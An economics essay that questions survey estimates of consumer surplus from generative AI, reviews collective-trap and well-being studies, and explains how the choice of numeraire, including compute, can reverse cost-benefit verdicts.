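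Research on other digital goods gives the method some support. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) compared choice experiments of this kind with others in which participants had to give up Facebook to receive the money, and found that the approaches agreed reasonably well. Nobody has published the same check for AI, and the Stanford researchers list it as future work. Paying a few hundred people to stay off AI tools for a month would be fairly easy, but verifying that they had done so would be harder, since AI is now built into search engines and office software.

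The wording of the question is another source of uncertainty. The researchers describe it in the paper as covering "all AI tools", but the wording in the appendix questionnaire is "any AI tool". Most people probably understood that they would lose all of them. Someone who thought they could keep Gemini while giving up ChatGPT would have accepted a much lower offer.

Using WTA rather than willingness to pay (WTP) also raises the total. The researchers defend this choice because respondents already have access to AI. But a household's budget limits only its WTP. About 9 percent of respondents lived in households with incomes of $25,000 a year or less. Such a household can refuse $500 a month to give up AI, but paying $500 a month to keep it would take at least 24 percent of its income. This may partly explain why the researchers found only a weak relation between income and valuations. If they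 had asked what people would pay, richer users would probably have given much higher figures than poorer ones, and the total might have been well below $172 billion.

The estimate is also a poor guide to the cost of delaying a new model, because people would keep the tools they already have.

The respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They may be more comfortable with technology than other Americans, and 56 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers reply that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from a different source, so an excess of enthusiasts on Prolific cannot inflate the user count. It could still inflate the average valuation, because AI users on Prolific may use AI more often than AI users elsewhere, and frequency of use is the best predictor of valuations. The respondents' education is less of a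 concern, because the researchers found no significant relation between having a college degree and valuations.

Age creates a smaller mismatch. The researchers set quotas to match the age, gender and ethnicity of the whole adult population, but excluded people who had never used AI. If AI users are younger than other adults, the sample contains too many older users, who gave somewhat higher valuations, and this raises the estimate. However, the user count leaves out everyone over 64, which lowers the total.

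The respondents seem to have been paying attention. The researchers included an invented service, NeuroVista AI, in the list of tools that people might have used, and nobody claimed to have used it. Fewer than 0.3 percent failed a more obvious check, which told them to select "Never". These results are reassuring about bots and careless clicking, but a careful person can still misjudge what a month without AI would be like.

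The researchers give three reasons why their total may be too low. The cap leaves out values above $500, people may forget the AI inside other products, and giving up AI for a year might be more than 12 times as bad as giving it up for a month. However, it could also be less than 12 times as bad. A student who loses AI during exams can't adjust in time, but over a year the same student might find a tutor or learn to write without help.

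Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs. If AI helps someone earn more, the amount they ask for should include the extra income, so an analyst who adds the $172 billion to an estimate of AI's effect on productivity could count the same gain twice. The survey also leaves out any gains to employers and their customers from that work. Besides real benefit, a person's answer can reflect pressure to keep up with colleagues who use AI, or a habit they would like to break.

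### Comparing the surplus with revenue

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab researchers conclude that consumers capture most of the gains from generative AI, because the consumer surplus of $172 billion is about 12 times the revenue of $14.2 billion. They describe the $14.2 billion in one place as worldwide revenue from generative AI tools, and in another as the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earn from consumers, excluding what businesses pay.

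The figure comes from a press release by the research firm Gartner (2025), which forecast in July 2025 what users worldwide would spend on generative AI models that year. The forecast includes spending by organisations and does not single out consumers or the four companies. Gartner (2026) later put the 2025 figure at $13.0 billion and forecast $28.3 billion for 2026. Using the 2026 forecast, which is for the right year, would cut the ratio from 12 to 6.

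Even the new forecast covers much less than AI companies earn. Nolan puts Anthropic's revenue at $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. The total of $28.6 billion is more than Gartner's forecast for the whole industry over the whole year. Gartner must be counting something narrower than company revenue, unless its forecast was badly wrong.

| Figure | Amount | Who pays | Period |
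|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, original forecast | $14.2 billion | All users of AI models | 2025 |
| Gartner, later figure | $13.0 billion | All users of AI models | 2025 |
| Gartner, later forecast | $28.3 billion | All users of AI models | 2026 |
| OpenAI revenue | $10 billion | About half from consumers | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic revenue | $17 billion | All customers | Third quarter of 2026 |

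All five figures are worldwide, while the surplus is for the United States only. The two companies' revenues also can't simply be added together, because they count sales through partners differently. *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, explains that Anthropic includes sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share from some partnerships. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the recorded revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under the one OpenAI uses for those partnerships.

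A like-for-like comparison would need revenue from the same people, for the same uses, in the same country and months as the survey, with all companies using one accounting method. It would also need to include what employers pay for tools that respondents use at work, since respondents counted these in their answers. But it should exclude spending on tools that no one in the survey was asked to value, such as a bank's AI agents for checking transactions.

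The 2024 comparison quoted by Marginal Revolution came closer to this standard. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared their estimate of $97 billion in gains for American users with roughly $7 billion of American revenue in the same year, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The revenue still included sales to businesses, which by itself would make the ratio too low.

For 2026, the published figures allow only a rough estimate. 孙 reports that consumers and businesses each brought in about half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, so consumers were paying it about $20 billion a year worldwide. If all other AI companies together earned the same amount from consumers, the total would be $40 billion. Even if Americans paid all of it, the July surplus of $183 billion would be more than four times as large. The surplus is only 1.7 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic from all customers, which was running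 at $108 billion a year. This lower ratio is misleading, because most of the additional revenue comes from businesses whose benefits the survey doesn't cover. American consumers therefore probably gain several times what they pay, although the ratio of 12 to 1 has no sound basis.

None of these ratios shows how the gains are divided between users and companies, because a company's gain is its producer surplus, not its revenue. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技, and Anthropic lost $567 million. These losses include research on future models, so they don't show that the companies lose money on each user. But if investors are paying part of the cost of today's services, some of the $183 billion is a transfer from them to users, and an analyst has to subtract that cost before counting the rest as a gain to society.

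## Do people's own valuations show what is good for them?

The estimate that Americans gain about $183 billion a year from AI is based on how much money they said they would accept to give it up. That figure equals a gain in welfare only if people choose what benefits them and their choices don't affect other people.

Some people may use AI mainly because others do, like a student who would rather nobody used it for essays but doesn't want to be the only one without it. Others may use it out of a habit they regret, or be wrong about what it does to them, for instance if they think it is teaching them maths when it is only doing the maths for them. Pressure to keep up and bad habits make people ask for more money to give up the service than it is worth to them, so the estimated surplus is too high. Mistaken beliefs can make the estimate too high or too low.

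### Quitting alone and quitting together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how other people's use affects the value of TikTok and Instagram. They recruited American college students in the summer of 2023, and their main results cover 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. Each student put a price on a four-week break from the platform in three situations:

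1. The student quits, and everyone else at the university stays.
2. The student quits after the researchers have offered all other participating students money to quit too.
3. The researchers deactivate the accounts of all participating students, including the student's own.

The students had a reason to answer truthfully. The researchers would draw a random offer and, if it was above a selected student's price, pay the student that amount to quit. A student who asked for too much could therefore only miss a good deal. In the third situation, one randomly chosen student would decide for everybody. The researchers would pay the others just enough to make up for their losses, so the student who decided could ignore those losses.

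| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Value of keeping the platform for everyone | −$24 | −$6 |

A negative value means that users would pay to be rid of the platform if the other students lost it too. With no money on offer, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users chose to remove their platform for everyone. The median Instagram user still valued keeping it at $10.

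These averages are enough to work out roughly how well off a TikTok user is in each situation. If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the values are:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students quit |
|---|---|---|
| You use it | −$24 | $39 |
| You quit | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is −$24 minus the $55 that a user needs to quit alone. Using TikTok is the better choice in both columns, but when everyone uses it, they all end up at −$24 instead of zero. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Bursztyn and colleagues call a product that causes it a "product market trap". Even fully rational people with perfect self-control can be caught in it. An agreement to quit would be hard to keep, because once the others had quit, each student would gain $39 by going back.

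The answers of students who didn't use TikTok fit this picture fairly well. These students are in the bottom left cell, and on average they would have paid $65 to make the others quit.

### What the usual survey question leaves out

The usual question asks one person to give up a service while everybody else keeps it. The answer combines two things:

payment to quit alone = value of the service existing − value of being a non-user among users

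For TikTok, that is −$24 − (−$79) = $55. Users ask for more money when being left out is worse, and the amount they ask for doesn't show how much of it comes from enjoying the service.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's question about AI has the same limitation. Suppose a company introduces AI and raises its targets, which leaves an employee $20 a month worse off than before. If that employee alone gave up AI, lost bonuses would leave them $100 a month worse off than before. The employee would therefore ask for $80 a month to give it up, and the survey would record an $80 gain even though AI had made the employee $20 worse off. A larger sample or more careful answers wouldn't correct this error.

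The question can also understate the benefit of AI. It leaves out any benefit people get from others' use of AI whether or not they use it themselves, such as when their doctor catches an illness with it.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make life worse for people without their product. Their example is the iPhone, which displays messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue. If the green bubbles embarrass people into buying iPhones, the surplus from iPhones appears to rise even though the phones are no better.

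The TikTok and Instagram results have two weaknesses. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably value the platforms more. The mass deactivation also never happened, because the researchers didn't sign up two-thirds of the students at any university. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45 percent, so many may have treated the question as partly hypothetical.

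Students couldn't state a negative price for quitting alone, since anyone who wants to quit can do so for free, and this may have raised the average. But even if everyone who asked for $0 had really valued the platform at −$210, the average payment for quitting alone would still have been $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

The researchers also ran the experiment with 272 users of map apps, to check whether students dislike technology companies or whether the wording pushed them toward removal. These users placed a clearly positive value on keeping map apps for everyone, so the wording alone is unlikely to explain the students' answers.

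I would put less weight on the exact amounts.

When the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57 percent of Instagram users and 33 percent of TikTok users said yes, which reverses the order of the dollar results.

### Parents who buy AI and would rather ban it

Three of the same economists looked for a similar trap in AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran two nearly identical experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers. Parents stated the most they would pay for their child to have a three-month premium AI subscription, normally priced at $60, in each of four scenarios where 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred had a chance to get the subscription, based on their answer for the scenario closest to the real figure.

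In the main experiment, willingness to pay (WTP) rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer use. WTP rises from about $17 when 20 percent of teenagers use AI to about $28 when 80 percent do, an increase of more than 60 percent.

All parents in this experiment read that AI improves students' writing while they use it. A random half also read that high school students who had learned with AI scored nearly 20 percent lower on quantitative reasoning when they later had to work without it. This warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on cognitive skills by about 16 percentage points, or 0.43 standard deviations. Their willingness to pay fell by only 36 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the share who would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI rose from 44 to 57 percent.

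The finding that the warning leaves demand unchanged depends on what else parents read. The second experiment left out the sentence about better writing, and the same warning cut WTP by about $4.20 from an average of $22.50. Parents seem to respond to bad news about AI, but less when they have just read about what their child would miss without it.

Parents might also pay more for a popular tool because they take its popularity as a sign of quality. If so, hearing that more teenagers use AI should make parents rate it more highly and want a ban less. In two follow-up experiments, hearing this had no significant effect on parents' support for a ban. One of the experiments also measured perceived quality and found no significant effect there either.

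The evidence for a trap is still weaker than for TikTok, because nobody asked parents how much they would pay to remove AI from every school. About 46 percent of parents in the main experiment wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenager use it. When asked why, 20 percent of this group (about 9 percent of all the parents) mentioned pressure to keep up, which was the most common kind of answer. Others allowed AI only outside schoolwork, or said they couldn't control what their teenager did. The researchers treat the 20 percent as a lower bound, since people don't always write down their real reasons.

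### Would the same thing happen at work?

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* extends the argument to firms and countries that adopt AI for fear of falling behind, but its experiments cover only parents. School is an unusually competitive case, since much of the value of a good grade comes from other students having worse ones, and the homework itself is of no use to anyone else.

Workers' dislike of AI doesn't prove that it is harmful overall, because paid work usually has a customer who may benefit. If every accountant in a town starts using AI, none of them gains an advantage over the others, and they might all prefer that it had never arrived. But if fees fall, their clients are better off.

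The comparison with school is closer when adults compete for a fixed number of places. If 100 applicants for one job all use AI to polish their cover letters, there is still one job, and each applicant has perhaps spent an extra evening on the letter. The employer may also find it harder to tell the applicants apart. Competition for promotions could work the same way, though some of the extra effort would produce something useful.

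### Habits and mistaken beliefs

Pressure and habit can be hard to separate. Bursztyn and colleagues asked TikTok and Instagram users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed on it. Of the TikTok users, 40 percent mentioned fear of missing out and 33 percent mentioned addiction. Of the Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction.

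A habit creates a conflict between a person's own choices. Someone might want $50 to give up an app starting tomorrow, yet be glad if it disappeared next year. Consumer surplus counts the $50 but not the wish to be rid of the app.

People with mistaken beliefs would choose differently if they knew more. Before reading the warning, parents on average expected unrestricted AI to improve quantitative skills, but the students in the field experiment did worse. People can also underrate AI. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that people underestimate how much a companion chatbot relieves their loneliness.

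### Measuring satisfaction instead

Well-being surveys avoid relying on people's choices by asking how their lives are going. A common unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = number of people × change in life satisfaction × years

If a service raised the life satisfaction of a million people by 0.1 points for a year, it would produce 100,000 WELLBYs. This total assumes that one point means the same for everybody. To compare the gain with costs in dollars, an analyst needs a price for a WELLBY. If an extra $5,000 a year raised someone's life satisfaction by a quarter of a point, a WELLBY would be worth $20,000 to that person.

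The most useful evidence on AI comes from a randomized trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 625 American ChatGPT users stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. About 84 percent of them used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The trial found no significant effect on mood, broader well-being or hours worked. Two weeks after it ended, the two-week group was still less lonely.

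The effect is small, and the groups differed in other ways. People who completed the two weeks earned an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the single day. Before the final survey, 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the dropouts, but their adjustment assumes that the data they had could account for who left.

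Every participant in this trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. Users who would refuse even $500 a month account for most of the estimated consumer surplus, and they would probably have turned the trial down. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI does nothing for people's broader well-being.

The gain may also be so small that a trial like this could easily miss it. The average user in the Stanford survey valued AI at $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year. At $20,000 per WELLBY, that is 0.075 points of life satisfaction. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect as large as the one on loneliness would be 0.2 points, nearly three times as much.

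A larger trial of the same kind would not reveal a collective trap either, because participants would still be giving up AI while everyone around them kept it, as in the usual survey question. To find out how people fare when nobody has AI, researchers would have to remove it from whole schools or towns.

Other trials suggest the effects depend on the product. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a tool designed to support students' well-being, and loneliness fell slightly faster among the students who had it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant differences between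 the groups. But as *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes, that trial had no group without a chatbot.

### Loneliness and AI friends

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that, in a 2026 Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, those who used AI as a friend were lonelier. The Gallup researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

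People with AI friends could be lonelier than other people even if AI friendship reduces loneliness. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of them make friends with an AI, as do a quarter of the other 800. If AI friendship has no effect on loneliness, 100 of the 300 people with AI friends are lonely (33 percent), compared with 100 of the 700 without (14 percent). If it instead ends loneliness for one in five of the lonely users, people with AI friends are still lonelier, at 27 percent against 14 percent.

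Following the same people over time helps somewhat. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

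National trends are also weak evidence of cause. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39 to 29 percent between September 2025 and May 2026. Over the same period, people began using chatbots in more personal ways, but few would credit chatbots with a fall that large.

### When to set people's choices aside

An analyst who lowers the surplus on the grounds that people choose badly is overriding their judgement, and that needs its own justification. Users know what they do with AI and what they would do without it, while the analyst usually has only average effects on a few survey scales. Someone who finishes a dissertation with AI and is slightly lonelier as a result may think it was well worth it, but a loneliness score doesn't measure the benefit of finishing the dissertation. Analysts may also be quicker to find mistakes in choices they dislike.

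Correcting for a collective trap is the easiest to defend, because the analyst still relies on people's own choices but asks about removing the service for everyone instead of quitting alone. Correcting for mistaken beliefs is harder, though researchers can inform people and then ask them again, as they did with the parents. Correcting for a regretted habit is the hardest, because the analyst has to decide whether to count what the person wants tonight or what they want for next year.

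Even a reliable negative total would not by itself justify a ban. In the experiment, 40 percent of TikTok users did not want it removed. Most Instagram users wanted to keep the platform although its average value was −$6, so deciding by majority vote would lead to the opposite result from adding up dollar values.

Most uses of AI may not involve a trap. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up about 77 percent of use, and relationships and personal reflection only 1.9 percent. Someone who asks how to fix a tap gains much the same whether or not the neighbours use AI, so such use is probably closer to a map app than to TikTok. Writing is less clear, because it includes school essays and cover letters, where the gain may depend on whether others use AI too.

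The right valuation also depends on the decision. If a safety test delays a chatbot and its users can't switch to another, they all lose it together, so the analyst should measure how much they value having the service available to everyone. If a company closes one person's account, the analyst should use the payment that person would need to quit while others keep using the service. For a rule that keeps AI out of every school, the analyst would need to know what parents and students would pay to have the rule or to avoid it. The experiments with parents did not measure this.

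## Does the choice of unit change the answer?

Suppose an analyst knew exactly what every parent and student would pay to have a rule about AI or to avoid it. To add up these values, the analyst would still have to choose a unit (the numéraire), almost certainly money. People differ in how much money they would give for another year of life or a cleaner river, so choosing a unit here is unlike choosing between feet and metres, which convert at the same rate for everyone.

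Brekke (1997), in *The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis*, showed that these differences can make a project pass in one unit and fail in another.

### Why the total depends on the unit

*Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?* (Brekke 1993), the working paper behind that article, gives an example with two people. The environmentalist would pay $100 for one more unit of environmental quality, and the materialist would pay one cent. A project improves the environment by one unit and costs each of them $1.

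| Net benefit | Materialist | Environmentalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In money | −$0.99 | +$99 | +$49 |
| In environmental units | −99 | +0.99 | −49 |

The materialist opposes the project in both rows and the environmentalist supports it in both, so only the sizes of the numbers change. The materialist values $1 as much as 100 units of environmental quality, so losing $1 is a small loss when measured in money and a large one when measured in environmental units. As a result, the project would pass in money even if only 1 percent of the population were environmentalists, and would fail in environmental units even if 99 percent were.

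The general result takes two lines. Suppose a person would pay *v* dollars for one unit of some good, receives *q* units of it from a project, and pays *c* dollars towards the cost:

net benefit in money = vq − c

net benefit in units of the good = q − c/v = (vq − c) ÷ v

Switching the unit from money to the good divides each person's net benefit by their own *v*. If *v* is the same for everyone, this divides the total by one number and can't change any ranking. If *v* differs between people, the switch is the same as keeping dollars and weighting each person's net benefit by 1/*v*. People with a high *v*, for whom money matters little compared with the good, therefore count for more when the unit is money than when it is the good. Brekke concludes that using money as the unit systematically favours those who value money least.

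Whether that helps or hurts a project that benefits everyone equally depends on who pays. If each person's share of the cost is proportional to their *v*, either everyone gains or everyone loses, so the unit doesn't affect whether the project passes. With equal shares, as in the example, people with a high *v* support the project, so measuring in money helps it. If costs rose more than in proportion to *v*, those people would oppose the project, and measuring in money would hurt it.

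### Two uses of AI in medicine

Hammitt applies the same reasoning to health, with two groups of people and two policies. He uses algebra, so the numbers and medical details below are invented.

A health service is considering two AI systems. System A reads scans at public clinics and would give patients there three more years of life. System B plans treatment at private hospitals and would give patients there one more year. We treat each group as a single person to keep the arithmetic simple. The clinic patient would pay up to $50,000 for an extra year of life and the hospital patient up to $200,000, mainly because the hospital patient is richer. Whichever system is chosen, each patient would pay $80,000 in tax.

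| | Clinic patient | Hospital patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, in money | +$70,000 | −$80,000 | −$10,000 |
| System B, in money | −$80,000 | +$120,000 | +$40,000 |
| System A, in life-years | +1.4 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
| System B, in life-years | −1.6 | +0.6 | −1.0 |

An analyst who adds up dollars would buy B and reject A, while one who adds up life-years would do the opposite, given the same facts and preferences. The verdicts reverse because the $80,000 tax is worth 1.6 years of life to the clinic patient but only 0.4 years to the hospital patient.

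Analysts often avoid the conflict by using one value of a life-year for everybody. At $125,000, A would score +$215,000 and B −$35,000. Many health agencies instead use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the cost of each life-year gained. That is about $53,000 for A and $160,000 for B, so A again looks better. Hammitt points out that this method combines two units, because it counts a life-year the same whoever gets it and a dollar the same whoever pays it.

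### What is special about money?

The best argument for money is that people can pay it to each other. If the health service buys system B, the hospital patient could give the clinic patient $80,000 and still be $40,000 better off. With system A, the clinic patient would have to hand over 0.4 years of life, which nobody can do. Hammitt therefore thinks money is the natural unit for anyone who relies on the Kaldor-Hicks test.

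The test doesn't require that the clinic patient actually receive the $80,000, though. Brekke argues that if compensation is easy to arrange, the government should insist on it, and if it is hard to arrange, the mere possibility of it isn't much of a reason to approve a project.

Defenders of the test usually answer that it measures efficiency, meaning the size of the total gain, and leaves its distribution to others. *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis* (Ellerman, 2014) uses a textbook example to show that this split between efficiency and distribution also depends on the unit. Mary has an apple that she values at 50 cents. John values it at $1 and buys it from her for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple to John creates 50 cents of value, while his payment to Mary only redistributes money.

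Measuring in apples reverses the result. An apple is worth one apple to everybody, so moving it creates nothing. But 75 cents is worth one and a half apples to Mary and three-quarters of an apple to John, so moving the money from John to Mary creates three-quarters of an apple. Economists who call the transfer of the apple efficient and the payment mere redistribution reach that conclusion because they measure in money.

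Another unit is sometimes the right one, too. Brekke considers people who differ only in income and all get the same extra welfare from a cleaner environment. If the aim is to maximize total welfare, adding up environmental units gives the correct answer for small changes, and adding up dollars does not. The reverse is true if people have equal incomes but unequal access to nature. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues more generally that using a good as the unit is equivalent to assuming that one more unit of it raises everyone's well-being equally. That is hard to believe of a dollar when some people are much richer than others. It is more plausible for a year of life, although a year in good health adds more to well-being than a year in constant pain.

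### Better weights instead of a better unit

Johansson (1998), in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?*, replied to Brekke that a properly conducted analysis gives the same answer in any unit. This requires weighting each person's gains by what they add to social welfare.

Suppose a dollar adds twice as much to welfare when it goes to the clinic patient. With a weight of 2 for the clinic patient and 1 for the hospital patient, the totals in money are:

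A: 2 × 70,000 − 80,000 = +60,000

B: 2 × (−80,000) + 120,000 = −40,000

In life-years, the weights have to change as well. A life-year is worth $50,000 to the clinic patient, and each of those dollars counts double, so its weight is 100,000. The hospital patient's life-year has a weight of 200,000:

A: 100,000 × 1.4 − 200,000 × 0.4 = +60,000

B: 100,000 × (−1.6) + 200,000 × 0.6 = −40,000

The unit no longer matters, but the ranking now depends on the weight. A ranks above B only if the clinic patient's dollar counts for at least a third more than the hospital patient's. Johansson accepts that nobody can observe how much a dollar adds to social welfare, and calls this a formidable problem for any project that affects more than one person. Drèze (1998), in *Distribution matters in cost-benefit analysis*, treats Brekke's result as another reason to stop using unweighted sums, and sees no plausible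 alternative to weights.

Brekke had already dealt with weights in the 1993 paper. He agrees that the theory requires them, but it doesn't specify their values, and few applied studies used any. Leaving them out isn't neutral, because it gives every dollar the same weight. The economists disagree about less than their titles suggest, since Johansson is right about how the theory works and Brekke is right about studies that simply add up dollars.

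Fleurbaey and Hammitt (2024) also object in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* that unweighted sums can produce cyclic rankings. In an example with numbers invented to fit one of their cases, Ann earns $20,000 a year and will live for 80 years, while Bob earns $100,000 a year and will live for 64. Both consider two lives equally good if yearly income times length of life is the same. A policy would swap their incomes and lifespans.

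Ann could pay up to $75,000 a year after the swap and be no worse off than before, because $25,000 × 64 equals $20,000 × 80. Bob would need $60,000 a year in compensation, because $80,000 × 80 equals $100,000 × 64. Ann could compensate Bob with $15,000 a year to spare, so the swap passes the test. But Bob is now where Ann was, so swapping back also passes by $15,000 a year. Swaps would keep passing the test forever, even though each one only exchanges the places of two people with identical preferences.

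The fuller version of the Kaldor-Hicks test blocks this circle, because Bob would pay up to $75,000 a year to prevent the swap and Ann would accept $60,000 to forgo it. Fleurbaey and Hammitt show that circles can still occur under the fuller test when there are three situations. Fixed weights, such as always counting Ann's dollars double, don't prevent them. The weights have to change with people's circumstances, so that a dollar counts for more when it goes to whoever is poor at the time.

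Changing the unit doesn't make the sum fair either. People are usually less willing to give up something they have little of, so a sum in money gives less weight to what poor people want, and a sum in life-years gives less to what people with short lives want. Fleurbaey and Hammitt allow one defence of money. If a government already redistributed income as well as possible, a small gain would be worth about the same to society whoever received it. This defence doesn't apply to life-years, because no government redistributes years of life directly.

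### How much difference does it make in real studies?

Brekke tested the effect using a survey that asked Norwegians what they would pay to halve air pollution from cars. The project was worthwhile at a cost of up to 685 kroner per person with money as the unit, but only up to 31 kroner with environmental quality as the unit.

Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, repeated the exercise with seven other surveys, in which people had stated what they would pay for environmental goods such as the protection of wetlands. When everyone pays the same amount and money is the unit, the highest acceptable cost is the ordinary average of willingness to pay (WTP). When the environmental good is the unit, it is the harmonic mean:

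highest acceptable cost = number of people ÷ sum of (1 ÷ each person's WTP)

A few very low values greatly reduce the harmonic mean. If nine people would pay $10 and one would pay five cents, the ordinary average is about $9, but the harmonic mean is 48 cents.

Changing the unit lowered the acceptable cost in all 18 groups of respondents across the seven surveys, by factors ranging from about 2 to 307. These cautious figures leave out everybody who would pay nothing. When Medin and colleagues instead assumed that these people would pay 5 percent of the lowest positive answer, the factors ranged from 23 to more than 22,000.

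The largest factors are sensitive to extreme answers. In the group with the factor of 307, answers ranged from half a penny to £1,000. In another group, with about 1,800 positive answers, removing the lowest one cut the factor from 11 to 5.9. Ten of the 18 groups had factors below 5, which is perhaps a better guide to the usual size of the effect, though that is still large enough to reverse many decisions.

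The choice of unit doesn't always change the answer. One project cost $43 to $65 per household per year, and its acceptable cost with the environmental unit was $85 to $97, so it still passed. But that calculation leaves out people who would pay nothing. If they are counted as willing to pay a tiny amount, the acceptable cost falls to $1.30 and the project fails.

The same method reverses the result for the three-month delay to the invented AI service. With 90 percent of users willing to pay $10 a month and 10 percent willing to pay $200, the ordinary average is $29 and the harmonic mean is about $11. Suppose, for simplicity, that the compute saved and the harm prevented are together worth $59 to each of the million users. If every dollar counts the same, three months of service is worth $87 per user, so the delay fails. Counting every month of service the same lowers that value to about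 $33, so the delay passes.

### Compute as the unit

AI companies plan their work in compute, and AI's costs and benefits could be measured in compute too. This would not change any ranking at a given date among people who buy compute at the same market price. If an hour on a chip costs $2, each buyer keeps buying until one more hour is worth just $2 to them. Every buyer therefore trades compute for money at the same rate, and measuring in chip-hours just divides each person's net benefit in dollars by two. Medin and colleagues note that the choice of unit makes no difference for ordinary goods in a competitive market, provided everyone buys some.

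But most people don't buy any compute. Suppose an extra chip-hour is worth the market price of $2 to an AI company, but only ten cents to a retired teacher who can't resell it. If the analyst converts dollars at each one's own rate, a $100 loss is 50 chip-hours for the company and 1,000 for the teacher, so the teacher's loss counts 20 times as much. A sum in compute would then favour people with no use for AI, because they value chip-hours least. Converting everyone's dollars at the market price would avoid this, but it would just express the sum in money in different units.

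Safety raises a different problem. A safer model is safer for everyone, so nobody can buy a lower risk of an AI accident for themselves alone, and no market price equalizes the rates at which people would trade money for lower risk. Suppose one person would pay $5 to reduce a risk by one in a million, another would pay $50, and a safety test that achieves this reduction costs each of them $20.

| Net benefit of the test | First person | Second person | Total |
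|---|---|---|---|
| In money | −$15 | +$30 | +$15 |
| In chip-hours at $2 | −7.5 | +15 | +7.5 |
| In one-in-a-million risk reductions | −3.0 | +0.6 | −2.4 |

Measuring in compute gives the same answer as measuring in money here, but measuring in safety reverses it. The safety test looks worse in units of safety because they give more weight to the person who would pay least for safety. That may be reasonable if the first person is poor and can't easily afford $20, but it would be less so if they are rich and don't mind the risk.

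### Discounting in different units

Units also matter when costs and benefits come at different times. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines the social discount factor as the amount of consumption today that is just worth giving up for one more unit at a later date. The discount rate is how fast this factor falls over time, and Greaves warns that its numerical value depends on how the analyst measures consumption.

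Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year. (The 30 percent is an assumption for the example.) With chip-hours at $2 today, $1 buys half an hour. If the buyer saves the dollar instead, it grows to $1.05, which next year buys 0.75 hours at $1.40. Half an hour today therefore trades for three-quarters of an hour next year, so the discount rate in compute is 50 percent:

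1 + rate in compute = (1 + rate in money) ÷ (1 + change in the price of compute) = 1.05 ÷ 0.70 = 1.50

An analyst who forgets this can approve projects that lose money. Suppose a project uses 100 chip-hours today, which cost $200, and frees 120 next year, which will be worth $168. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that $168 is worth $160 today, so the project loses money. But if the analyst applies the 5 percent rate to the chip-hours themselves, the 120 hours count as 114 today and the project passes. The correct rate for chip-hours is 50 percent, which makes the 120 hours equivalent to 80 today (120 ÷ 1.5). Over ten years, using 5 percent instead of 50 percent would overstate the value of future compute by a factor of about 35.

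The same formula works for other goods. If people's willingness to pay for a year of life rises by 2 percent a year, the discount rate for life-years is lower than the rate for money.

| Unit | Assumed change in its price per year | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Money | None | 5% |
| Life-years | +2% | 2.9% |
| Compute | −30% | 50% |
| Compute, if it becomes scarcer | +13.1% | −7.2% |

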